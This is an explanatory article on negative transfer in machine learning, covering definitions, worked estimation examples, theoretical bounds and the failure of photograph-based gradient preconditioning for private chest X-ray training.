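# Negative Transfer from Mismatched Proxy Datasets in Pretraining and Preconditioning

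## What a proxy dataset is and when transfer counts as negative

Transfer learning uses data from one task to improve a machine-learning model on another. Engineers use it when they have little usable data for the task they care about, called the target task, but plenty for a similar one. The similar task's data is the proxy dataset, or source dataset. A proxy often helps, but sometimes the model performs worse on the target task than it would have without one. Researchers call this negative transfer.

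Suppose a hospital wants a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its radiologists may have labelled only a few hundred scans, too few to train a large neural network from scratch. Or they may have labelled many scans, but privacy rules limit how much the model may reveal about any one patient. Large public collections of labelled photographs are free to download, and the hospital's engineers can use one in two different ways. The difference between them depends on how training works.

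A neural network computes its answers from adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, which may run to many millions. A loss function scores how wrong the answers are. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Training takes a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats with a fresh batch. With θ for the parameters, g for the batch gradient and η for the step size, each step is

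θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t).

Pretraining changes θ(0), the place where this process starts. The engineers first train the network on the public photographs and then continue on the hospital's scans, a second stage known as fine-tuning. Preconditioning leaves the starting point alone and changes the step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η P g(t),

where P is a matrix that the engineers estimate from the public data. P may stretch some directions and shrink others, or it may be a projection, which deletes every part of the gradient outside a few chosen directions.

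Enough target data can correct a bad starting point from pretraining, because every later gradient comes from the target task, but a bad preconditioner P affects every step. If P is a fixed projection that removes a direction the target task needs, the weights never move in that direction, no matter how many scans the hospital adds.

The term "negative transfer" comes from psychology, where it means that earlier learning interferes with a new task rather than merely failing to help (*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, 2026). In experiments from 1976–78, a small neural network that had already learned the letters E and F needed eight training presentations to learn A and B, while a network with no earlier training needed two (Bozinovski, 2020, *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*). Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005),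 in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, asked how to detect harmful transfer with very few target examples, a problem machine-learning researchers still work on.

### The negative transfer gap

To say that a proxy "hurt" a model is to compare it with something, and the choice of comparison turns out to matter a good deal. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a formal definition. Let A be a training algorithm, S the source data, T the target data, and R the expected error of the resulting model on the target task. The negative transfer gap is

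gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)).

The first term is the error after training with both datasets, and the second is the error of the same algorithm when the source is empty. Negative transfer occurs when the first term minus the second is positive. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to pretraining. The first term becomes the error of a pretrained model after adaptation to the target data, and the second becomes the error of a model trained on the target data from scratch. *When to Transfer* (2025) uses the opposite sign. Its "transfer gain" is the target-only error minus the error with the source, so a positive value means the source helped.

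Comparing the same algorithm with and without the source data avoids the problems that Wang and colleagues identify in two other definitions of negative transfer. The first compares the best possible algorithm that receives the source with the best possible algorithm that does not. Negative transfer could then never happen, because an algorithm that receives the source can ignore it and match the best target-only method. The second compares a particular transfer algorithm with the best possible target-only algorithm. A weak algorithm that ignores its source data would then count as a case of negative transfer, although nothing had transferred. Nobody could measure the error of the best possible algorithm anyway.

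A fair no-transfer baseline is the same model trained on the target data alone and tuned with equal care. A pretrained network often does best with a smaller step size and fewer steps than a network that starts from random weights. Tuning these settings for the pretrained model and reusing them for the baseline puts the baseline at a disadvantage, which may make a harmful proxy look harmless.

Rosenstein and colleagues' experiment shows how the choice of baseline can change whether transfer appears negative. They collected 3,966 labelled examples from 21 people and trained models to predict whether a given person would accept a meeting invitation. One person served as the target, with between 2 and 32 training examples, and other people's data served as the source. Their algorithm fits separate simple models to the source data and the target data, and pulls the two sets of parameters towards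 each other with a strength that depends on the data. The algorithm almost always did at least as well as a model trained on all the data pooled together. But for many pairs of dissimilar people it did significantly worse than a model trained on the target person alone, and only this comparison tests for negative transfer.

Whether transfer counts as negative depends as much on the amount of target data as on the baseline. Wang and colleagues used photographs of office objects in 31 categories, with product pictures from Amazon's website as the source and pictures from an SLR camera as the target. To degrade the source, they gave each source image a 70% chance of random distortion, such as rotation or speckle noise, and an independent 70% chance of a randomly chosen label. They used a domain-adversarial neural network, which learns to classify images while a second network is trained to distinguish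 source from target using the features the first one computes. Training pushes the first network towards features on which the second one fails. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The column without the source is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Target training images with labels | With source | Without source | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 21.3 | 4.1 | −17.2 |
| 10% | 49.6 | 50.8 | +1.2 |
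| 30% | 70.2 | 79.1 | +8.9 |
| 50% | 70.6 | 89.4 | +18.8 |

The source is equally bad in every row. With no target labels, the baseline is close to guessing (one in 31, or 3.2%), so even a bad source improves on it. By the last row, the baseline reaches 89.4%, while the transfer algorithm has levelled off near 70%. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026) found a similar dependence in software engineering, using models that locate the code responsible for a reported bug. For two of the models, the gain from other projects' data fell as the target project's own stock of bug reports grew, with correlations of −0.65 and −0.56.

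Rosenstein and colleagues found that both the benefit and the harm of transfer faded as target examples accumulated. The apparent contradiction with the domain-adversarial network's results probably comes from the difference in algorithms. A model that can weaken the link between source and target lets the target data outweigh the source as the target set grows, whereas the domain-adversarial network keeps matching the two sets of features however many target labels it has. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of target labels as mixed for a related reason. More labels raise the baseline that transfer has to beat, but they also help a good algorithm identify which parts of the source to rely on.

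The same data can therefore cause negative transfer under one algorithm and not under another. On the Amazon-to-SLR task, with the same damage and with labels on 10% of the target training images (at most three per category), Wang and colleagues measured a gap of +20.5 points for an older statistical method, +2.3 for the domain-adversarial network and −7.2 for a method that trains an image generator. They suspect that the adversarial methods do worse than some simpler ones here because they are better at forcing the two domains together, and so transfer more of the source's flaws. Their remedy is a gate that gives suspect source examples less weight. Jiang and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which aggressive adaptation methods gain more from a good source but lose more from a bad one.

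### Lost benefit

A poorly matched proxy can still improve on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's classifier reaches 70% accuracy with no proxy, 74% after pretraining on a poor proxy and 78% after pretraining on a good one. The poor proxy's gap in error is 26 − 30 = −4 points, so transfer is positive. The four points between 74% and 78% are the benefit lost by using the poor proxy instead of the good one. If the poor proxy had led to 67% accuracy, the gap would be +3 points and transfer would be negative.

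At 74% the hospital should use the poor proxy unless it can find a better one, and at 67% it should drop the proxy.

Papers do not always distinguish negative transfer from one proxy doing worse than another. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding under the heading of negative transfer that pretraining on legal text alone works better for classifying legal documents than pretraining on more varied text. This finding compares two proxies, but the survey's own formula requires a comparison with a model trained from scratch. Without that baseline, the finding does not show whether either proxy caused negative transfer.

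### Kinds of mismatch

A proxy can differ from the target in its inputs, in the relation between inputs and labels, or in its set of labels. X-rays from another manufacturer's scanner are different inputs, but a shadow that means pneumonia on one machine also means pneumonia on the other. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If two hospitals use different criteria for pneumonia, the same scan can have different labels, so the relation between inputs and labels differs. A collection of photographs labeled as dogs or cups shares no labels with the radiologist's X-rays. Real proxies usually differ from the target in several of these ways.

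Shifts in the inputs alone seem to do the least harm, at least when the two datasets are otherwise close. Wang and colleagues tested this with webcam pictures as the source and SLR pictures as the target, with 30% of the target labels available. When they distorted every source image but left all the labels correct, the domain-adversarial network still gained from the source, with a gap of −6.5. When they distorted only 70% of the images but also randomised 70% of the labels, the gap was +1.8, meaning the source did harm. The webcam and SLR collections resemble each other closely, so we can infer little from this result about inputs as far apart as photographs and X-rays. In the limiting case, where the source labels are purely random, there is nothing in them to learn, and an algorithm that fits them will almost surely do worse on the target.

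When the source and target datasets have different label sets, whether transfer counts as negative can depend on which labels are scored. *Transfer Learning for Avian Bioacoustics under Sparse Positive Labels* (2026) reports an experiment in recognising birds from sound that used recordings from a 2021 competition as a source for a 2026 benchmark. On the species that the 2021 data cover, average precision (a ranking score whose maximum is 1) rose from 0.440 to 0.605. Averaged over all the species in the 2026 benchmark, it fell from 0.491 to 0.485, and a version of the score that pools all the predictions fell further, from 0.630 to 0.574.

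### Differential privacy and the demand for public data

The hospital with many scans and strict privacy limits has a different reason to want a proxy. Trained models can memorise individual training examples, and attackers have recovered such examples from published models. Differential privacy is the standard guarantee against this. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state it for a randomised procedure M and any two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single record. For every set of possible outputs O,

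Pr[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ O] + δ.

Including one patient's scan in the data can make any outcome more likely by at most a factor set by the budget ε. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which is a far weaker guarantee. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, preferably below one divided by the number of records.

The usual way to train a network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that Google has used differential privacy to train a whole language model, VaultGemma.

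1. Draw a random batch, including each example with a fixed small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each of these gradients to a maximum length C: a gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σC, to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B and take a step in the opposite direction.

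Clipping has to come before averaging, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses, because clipping limits any one person's influence. Once no gradient is longer than C, adding or removing one scan changes the sum by at most C, and noise proportional to C can hide the change. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so the engineers must track the total. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, their accounting method gives a total of ε ≈ 1.26 after 10,000 steps, compared with 9.34 under an older method.

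The trouble is the size of the noise. It goes into every parameter, because the guarantee must hold whichever way a patient's gradient happens to point. Zhang (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, gives the expected squared length of the noise in the averaged gradient as

d σ² C² / B²,

where d is the number of parameters. The length itself thus grows with the square root of d. Suppose σ = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000. For a network with 10,000 parameters the noise has a length of about 0.1. At a million parameters the length is about 1, which is already the greatest length the average of the clipped gradients can have, and at 100 million it is about 10. The privacy cost is the same in all three cases. A larger network gets more noise for the same guarantee, and the signal cannot grow to match because clipping caps it.

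Engineers can compute on public data without clipping or noise and without using any of the privacy budget. *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* (Gu, Kamath and Wu, 2023) identifies pretraining and preconditioning as the two main ways of doing so. Pretraining lets the network learn general features before the noise begins, which leaves less for the private steps to do. Preconditioning relies on the tendency of gradients to stay near a small number of directions during training. Zhang found that the top 10% of parameters held 86.4% of the gradient's squared length. If engineers use public gradients to find k such directions, they can project each private gradient onto them before adding noise, which reduces d in the formula to k. With 1,000 directions, the noise in the million-parameter example falls from about 1 to about 0.03.

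A projection also discards the part of the private gradient outside the chosen directions. Zhang, who selects parameters using only private data, shows that for a single step the restriction helps only if the discarded gradient energy is smaller than the noise energy it avoids. The same condition applies to directions estimated from a proxy. Directions that suit photographs of cups may miss most of an X-ray gradient, in which case the update contains less noise but hardly any signal.

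Whether a given public dataset is more useful for pretraining or preconditioning has to be tested. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) notes that pretraining needs a large public dataset and a lot of computation to reach reasonable accuracy. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) compared methods for private training on a set of face photographs at ε = 2, giving each method the same public data, between 50 and 5,000 samples. Using the public data only to set the starting weights gave the weakest benefit per sample. Both uses assume that the public data resemble the private data. In Zhang's judgement, this assumption routinely fails for clinical records, rare diseases and financial risk, which are among the fields where privacy matters most.

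## Small estimation problems where the harm can be calculated

In a small enough estimation problem, we can calculate exactly how much proxy data will help or harm with a few lines of algebra, which nobody can do for a large X-ray model pretrained on photographs. The smallest problem of this kind is estimating one average.

### Estimating an average

Suppose a hospital wants to know the average level of a blood marker among its patients. It measures n of them, and the marker varies between patients with variance σ². The average of the n measurements has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A national registry covers so many people that its average has practically no sampling error. But the registry's population differs from the hospital's, so its average is off by some amount δ (unrelated to the δ of differential privacy). The hospital can mix the two averages, giving the registry a weight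 λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = (1 − λ) × hospital average + λ × registry average.

Expected squared error is variance plus squared bias. The hospital's share of the estimate contributes the variance and the registry's share contributes a bias of λδ, so

error = (1 − λ)² σ²/n + λ² δ².

Setting λ = 0 gives the no-transfer baseline, σ²/n.

With σ² = 1, δ = 0.2 and λ = ½, the baseline error for 25 patients is 0.04 and the mixed estimate's error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the proxy halves the error. With 100 patients, the baseline error is 0.01 and the mixed estimate's error is 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125, which is 25% worse. The two errors are equal at n = 75. The registry is the same in all three cases, and extra patients reduce the hospital's sampling error but not the 0.01 that comes from the registry's bias. Similarly, the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' transfer algorithm levelled off while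 their baseline's kept rising.

A weight of ½ was an arbitrary choice. The error is a quadratic function of λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + δ²).

| Patients | Error without proxy | Error at λ = ½ | Best weight | Error at best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.50 | 0.0200 |
| 75 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.25 | 0.0100 |
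| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0106 | 0.06 | 0.0024 |

With 100 patients, a weight of 0.2 reduces the error to 0.008, so the registry that did harm at λ = ½ now helps. The harm therefore depended on the weight as well as the data. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight beats the baseline, so at n = 100 any positive weight below 0.4 helps.

This holds in general. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, study companies that want to reuse old A/B tests when estimating the effect of a new product change. Their proxy has sampling error of its own, with variance V, which simply adds to δ² in the formula for the best weight. They prove that with this weight the error always falls, by

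(σ²/n)² / (σ²/n + V + δ²).

The amount is positive no matter how biased the proxy is, though it may be tiny. Several proxies can do better than one, because if one registry's estimate is too high and another's is too low, a suitable mixture cancels part of the bias.

### When the bias is unknown

The best weight depends on δ. A hospital that knew δ could subtract it from the registry average, but in practice it has to estimate δ from the same few patients. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that this is at least as hard as the original problem. The natural estimate of δ is the difference between the two averages, which contains all the sampling error of the hospital's average. For a single normally distributed quantity, an old result in statistics shows that no method beats the plain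 sample average at every possible value of the bias.

The obvious method is to substitute the observed difference for δ in the formula for λ*. With 100 patients, the observed difference is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, which gives weights from 0.5 down to 0.1. Averaged over normally distributed samples, this method's error is about 0.0118, which is worse than the 0.01 from ignoring the registry and the 0.008 from an oracle that knows δ. With 25 patients the method helps, with an error of about 0.031 compared with 0.04 without the registry.

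Oberst and colleagues define a method's bias threshold as the largest bias at which it still beats using the target data alone. In one simulation, they gave the biased and unbiased estimates the same variance, 1/n, with n = 1,000. The plug-in method just described had a threshold of about 2/√n, the highest of any method they tried. Most methods did worst when the bias was between 3/√n and 5/√n, which is large enough to add appreciable error but hard to distinguish from chance. When the bias is very large, the plug-in method gives the proxy almost no weight, so its error returns to the baseline.

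### Linear regression with pretrained models

Pretraining poses the same problem with many unknown numbers in place of one. A linear regression model predicts an output y as a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise, and the unknown is the list of d weights, β. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, analyse a target task with n examples and one or more models that someone has already trained on related source tasks. They pick the weights w that minimise

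(sum of squared errors on the target data) + nα × (squared distance from w to the pretrained weights).

The number α has the same role as λ in the hospital example. A large α keeps w close to the pretrained weights, and a small α lets the target data determine w.

Their baseline is ridge regression, which minimises the same expression with zeros in place of the pretrained weights. Boharon and Dar tune α for both methods. If the inputs and the true weights both follow normal distributions with no preferred direction, tuned ridge regression has the lowest expected error of any method that uses only the target data. A transfer method with lower expected error must therefore be using information from the pretrained model that is not in the target data.

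Unpenalized least squares would be too weak a baseline, because when n is close to d it fits the noise and its error grows very large. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) compared a network trained from scratch with a pretrained network whose features had nothing in common with the target task. Near n = d the pretrained network still won, because the scratch network's error was diverging. They call this anomalous positive transfer. The effect would disappear against a tuned ridge model, which can always fall back on predicting zero, and that is better than fitting useless features.

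For a single pretrained model, fitted by least squares on N source examples, transfer beats tuned ridge regression when

τ² + d s² / (|d − N| − 1) < b.

- b is the expected squared length of β, the strength of the signal in the target task.
- τ² is the expected squared distance between the source task's true weights and the target's.
- s² is the variance of the noise in the source labels.
- d is the number of weights, and N must differ from it by at least two.

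The formula assumes that source inputs have no preferred direction and that the two tasks' weights differ only by random noise (or by that noise plus a known rotation). When N is larger than d, the left side is the expected squared distance between the pretrained weights and β. The right side is the expected squared distance between zero and β. So pretraining helps if the pretrained weights are a better first guess for β than zero. The same is true when N is smaller than d, because a common factor cancels from both sides.

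Let d = 128, b = 1 and τ² = s² = 0.5, and suppose the source task stays the same while the number of source examples N changes. With N = 512 the left side is 0.5 + 64/383 ≈ 0.67, so pretraining helps. With N = 256 it is 0.5 + 64/127 ≈ 1.004, so pretraining does very slight harm. With N = 140 it is about 6.3. The left side exceeds 1 for every N below d, so pretraining on fewer examples than weights always does harm here.

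The condition does not depend on the number of target examples n. In the blood-marker example, adding patients turned a helpful proxy into a harmful one because λ stayed at ½ while n grew. Here both methods retune α for every n and differ only in the point they pull the weights towards. More target data shrinks the gap between them but doesn't change which one does better.

Tuning α cannot remove the harm either, because setting α to zero gives plain least squares, not ridge regression. A method that pulled the estimate towards both zero and the pretrained weights, with a separately tuned strength for each, would include ridge regression as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. Shrinking the pretrained weights towards zero first has much the same effect, and a later section discusses regularizing the source model in this way.

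With m pretrained models, the right side of the condition becomes

b × [m + (m − 1)(1 − r)],

where r is N/d or 1, whichever is smaller. Two models with N = 256 give a right side of 2 against the same 1.004 on the left, so two models that each do slight harm alone are helpful together. Their errors are independent and partly average out. That independence is an assumption of the theory, and it seems optimistic for real proxies. Ten networks pretrained on the same kind of photographs would share most of their faults, and averaging does not remove a shared fault. The condition also requires b, τ² and s², which nobody knows in practice, so Boharon and Dar themselves describe it as oracle knowledge.

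### An upper bound on the target error

For more general models an exact formula is out of reach, and theorists prove bounds instead. The best known comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible labels, for example a program that sorts product reviews into positive and negative and has to move from book reviews to clothing reviews. For every classifier in a chosen class,

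target error ≤ source error + ½D + J.

D is a divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers in the class, and compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. D is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. J is the error of the best joint model: the smallest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. If J is large, no one classifier suits both tasks, and training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target. (With finite samples the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

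The proof compares the classifier with the best joint model, h*. The classifier's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. By the definition of D, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on source inputs plus ½D. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

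Suppose, with invented numbers, that the source error is 5%, ½D is 20% and J is 4%, so the target error is at most 29%. If a model trained on the target data alone has an error of 15%, this bound doesn't show whether the source does harm, because the transferred classifier's actual error could be 28% or 6%. An upper bound below the baseline would rule out harm, but no upper bound can prove it. Proving harm takes a lower bound, an exact calculation like those above, or an experiment.

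The bound is often too loose to rule out harm either. Ben-David and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. They estimated the divergence by training a classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews, which needs no sentiment labels. With books or DVDs as the source, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. Estimating J would have required many target labels, and they left it out because they judged it small for this task.

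They also bound the error of a classifier trained on a weighted mixture of both datasets. Above a certain number of target examples, the bound is lowest with no weight on the source, however much source data there is. This cut-off is about 3,130 target examples for a model with 1,600 word features and a total divergence of 0.715. In the blood-marker example, a small enough weight on the registry always helped, because the bias term in the exact error is λ²δ², which is negligible at small λ. The bias term in the bound is proportional to the weight, so even a little source data may add more to the bound than it removes. The cut-off is a property of the bound, and real harm need not begin there. Still, the curves of measured test error had much the same shape as the bound, and the weights that minimised the bound gave low test error in every comparison, so the bound was a useful guide to weighting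 even where its numerical value was meaningless.

### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, argue that divergences like D can be far too pessimistic. In their example, a classifier labels every point on a line above some cut-off as positive, and the correct cut-off is ½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and source inputs evenly between 0 and 2. If training on source data puts the cut-off at 0.6, the classifier is wrong on 10% of target inputs and 5% of source inputs. For any cut-off between 0 and 1, the target error is twice the source error, so both errors fall to zero as source data accumulates.

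The divergence does not change, however. Cut-offs at 0 and at 1 disagree on every target input and on half of the source inputs, so ½D is ½ and the bound cannot guarantee better accuracy than guessing. Hanneke and Kpotufe use a narrower divergence that compares classifiers only with the correct one, and it is still ¼.

They propose to measure instead how fast the target error falls as the source error falls. Let the excess error of a classifier be its error minus that of the best classifier in the class. The source has transfer exponent ρ if, for some constant C and every classifier in the class,

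(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error).

In the cut-off example, ρ = 1 and C = 2. If the correct cut-off is instead 0 and the density of source inputs near it is proportional to the distance from 0, misplacing the cut-off by t adds about t² to the source error but about t to the target error, so ρ = 2. A cut-off with an excess source error of 0.01 can then have an excess target error of around 0.1.

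*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent ρ to mean that N source examples are worth about N^(1/ρ) target examples. For example, 10,000 source examples are worth about 10,000 target examples at ρ = 1, 100 at ρ = 2, and 10 at ρ = 4, though differences in label noise between the datasets change these figures. The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. In the example with thinning inputs, swapping source and target gives an exponent of 1, so transfer is easy one way and hard the other, which no symmetric distance between datasets can express. The exponent can also fall below 1 when source inputs crowd around the cut-off, and a source example is then worth more than a target example.

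Hanneke and Kpotufe prove upper and lower bounds on the best achievable error that match up to logarithmic factors. Up to constant factors, a learner does as well as possible by using only the more informative dataset. The learner cannot know in advance which dataset that is, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that does not require knowing ρ. It picks the classifier with the lowest source error among those that cannot be distinguished from the best one using the target data.

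Constant factors matter for negative transfer. In the blood-marker problem, the better of the two averages alone has at most twice the error of the best mixture. A theory that ignores factors of two is too coarse to show the 25% harm at n = 100. The lower bound also describes the worst pair of datasets with a given exponent, and the error may be much lower for a particular hospital's pair. If the best source classifier is not also best for the target, the exponent is infinite, and drawing useful conclusions about the source requires a modified definition.

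### Why the distance between datasets can mislead

The transfer exponent depends on both the class of classifiers and the data. Tahir and colleagues prove that some standard distances between datasets can be arbitrarily large even when the proxy is excellent.

They consider a network that computes a set of features from its input and then a weighted sum of those features. Source and target share the same inputs, and the label is a function of the input plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². Let the source function be f, and let the target function be g = −cf for some positive number c. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, then works out as

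(average of (f − g)²) / 2σ² = (1 + c)² × (average of f²) / 2σ².

If f² averages 1 and σ² = 0.04, the divergence is 50 at c = 1 and 1,250 at c = 9, and it grows without limit as c increases. Yet the source and target need exactly the same features. An engineer who keeps the pretrained features only has to multiply the output weights by −c, which takes very little target data.

Their theorem makes the same claim for the Dudley metric, another distance between distributions, but that claim cannot be right as stated because the metric compares the averages of functions whose values lie between −1 and 1, so it never exceeds 2. The argument about the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not depend on this claim and still holds.

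Whether the proxy with the flipped sign helps depends on the algorithm. Suppose c = 1 and the engineer, unaware of the flip, uses the regression method from earlier, which pulls all the weights towards the pretrained ones. The squared distance from the correct weights is 4b for the pretrained weights and b for a list of zeros, so the proxy does harm. A number computed from the two datasets alone is the same whichever algorithm is used, so it cannot predict whether the proxy will help.

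Tahir and colleagues argue that transfer depends on how much of the target function the learned features can express. They work this out exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. The true source and target weights are unit vectors with an angle θ between them. If pretraining starts from very small weights and has unlimited source data, the hidden layers keep only the direction of the source weights. Freezing those layers and refitting the output layer leaves an error of about sin²θ, which no amount of target data removes.

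If θ = 30° and σ² = 0.04, then sin²θ = 0.25. With half as many target examples as weights (n = d/2), training from scratch has an error of 0.54, and the frozen features reduce it. With n = 2d, the scratch error is 0.04, and the frozen features make it about six times as large. A ridge penalty on the output weights increases the error further. The frozen features do harm for the same reason as a fixed projection that deletes a direction the target task needs. Gradient subspace distance, explained in the next section, is an attempt to measure this kind of mismatch before training.

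Nonlinear networks behaved similarly in the paper's simulations. The target function had 100 hidden units, and the source function was the same function with a fraction of those units deleted. A network of 1,000 units was pretrained on the source function. Using its frozen features was worse than training from scratch once there was enough target data for the scratch network's error to fall below the error due to the part of the target that the source's remaining units could not express.

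Fine-tuning all the layers avoids the permanent error, but it can still do worse than training from scratch when target data is scarce. In the deep linear network with n below d, fine-tuning does better if θ is under 60° and worse if θ is between 60° and 90°. The squared distance between two unit vectors at angle θ is 2 − 2cos θ, which reaches 1 at 60°. Beyond that angle, the pretrained weights are further from the correct weights than zeros are, which is the same test as in the regression problem. Once n exceeds d, fine-tuning and training from scratch reach the same weights, so pretraining makes no difference in this model.

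## Chest X-ray models preconditioned with everyday photographs

In the deep linear network, frozen features that missed part of the target function left an error that more target data could not remove. Private training runs a similar risk when engineers use public data to choose a few gradient directions to favour. Gu and colleagues measured a severe case on chest X-rays, using Gradient Embedding Perturbation (GEP) as the preconditioning method and everyday photographs as the public data.

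### Gradient Embedding Perturbation

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, proposed GEP as a replacement for the clipping and noise steps of DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take some public images, typically 2,000, give them random labels, and compute the network's gradient for each one.
2. Find the k perpendicular directions that account for most of the squared length of these public gradients. Together they span the public subspace.
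3. Compute the gradient of each private example and split it in two: the part inside the public subspace, which k numbers describe, and the remainder, which has as many entries as the network has parameters.
4. Clip the inside part to a maximum length S₁ and the remainder to a smaller maximum length S₂.
5. Add up the inside parts over the batch and add noise proportional to S₁. Add up the remainders and add noise proportional to S₂. Put the two sums back together, divide by the batch size and take a step.

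Random labels are good enough because the label often has little effect on a gradient's direction. In linear regression, for instance, the gradient for one example always lies along the input, and the label changes only the gradient's length and sign.

For a network with d parameters, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the summed gradient has an expected squared length of dσ²C². For GEP it is

2σ² (k S₁² + d S₂²),

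where the factor of 2 pays for releasing two noisy sums in place of one. In Gu and colleagues' X-ray experiment, d was about 28,000, k was 100, S₁ was 3 and S₂ was 1. The noise then has a length of about 240σ, compared with about 502σ for DP-SGD with a clipping length of 3. Nearly all of the 240σ comes from the remainder. GEP therefore saves noise only because it clips the remainder at 1, which does little damage if the public subspace has already captured most of the gradient.

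A model with two parameters shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a private batch contains two examples with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), which sum to (6, 0), and that k = 1 and the public gradients all lie along (0.8, 0.6), about 37° away from that sum. The private gradients have components of length 3 and 1.8 inside the public subspace, and remainders of length 1 and 2.6. With clipping thresholds of 3 for the components and 1 for the remainders, only the second remainder is shortened. The sum before noise is (5.04, 1.28), which leans 14° towards the public direction. Discarding the remainders would give (3.84, 2.88), which leans 37°.

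If the public direction is (0, 1) instead, the parts along it cancel and both remainders shrink from length 3 to length 1. The sum, (2, 0), points the right way but is only a third as long as it should be, and the noise is as large as before.

Some methods discard the remainder. *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension* (2020) keeps only the projection of the noisy gradient onto the public subspace. Yu and colleagues tested an equivalent version of their own method, GEP. The private data were MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the public data were random photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. At ε = 2 the network reached 93.1% accuracy without the remainder, 94.7% under ordinary DP-SGD and 96.3% under full GEP. The version without the remainder was also less accurate than DP-SGD at ε = 5 and ε = 8, although it was more accurate on two other datasets.

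A larger privacy budget does not reduce this error, because the error comes from the projection and not from the noise. Yu and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, with public images from the same source as the private ones. At ε = 0.1 the version without the remainder beat DP-SGD by 91.0% to 88.2%, but at ε = 2 it was level or very slightly behind, at 93.2% to 93.4%. In the blood-marker registry with its fixed weight, the bias likewise stayed the same while the baseline's error fell. *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) projects private gradients onto a public subspace to locate people's joints in images. Its error bound also has separate terms for the noise and for the error inherited from the public data.

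### The result on ChestX-ray14

Gu and colleagues used 78,466 images from ChestX-ray14, a collection of frontal chest X-rays labelled for 14 lung diseases, as private training data. They trained only the final classification layer of a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, at ε = 2. They tried three sources of public data for GEP: 2,000 held-out images from ChestX-ray14; KagChest, a set of X-rays of children aged one to five from a medical centre in Guangzhou; and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of everyday objects.

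| Public data for GEP | AUC | Difference from DP-SGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out ChestX-ray14 | 69.02% | +4.12 |
| KagChest | 66.62% | +1.72 |
| None (DP-SGD) | 64.90% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.80% | −16.10 |

An AUC of 48.80% is chance level. Given one scan with a disease and one without, the model would do no better than a coin flip at telling them apart. The pretrained layers were intact, so privately training the last layer had no benefit.

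This is negative transfer in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues' definition requires comparing the same algorithm with and without source data. The 64.90% baseline in effect provides that comparison, because GEP with k = 0 has no public subspace and reduces to DP-SGD. Every run, including the baseline, started from ImageNet pretraining, so "no public data" means none for preconditioning. KagChest lost some of the potential benefit but still helped, beating the baseline by 1.7 points and falling 2.4 points short of the held-out X-rays.

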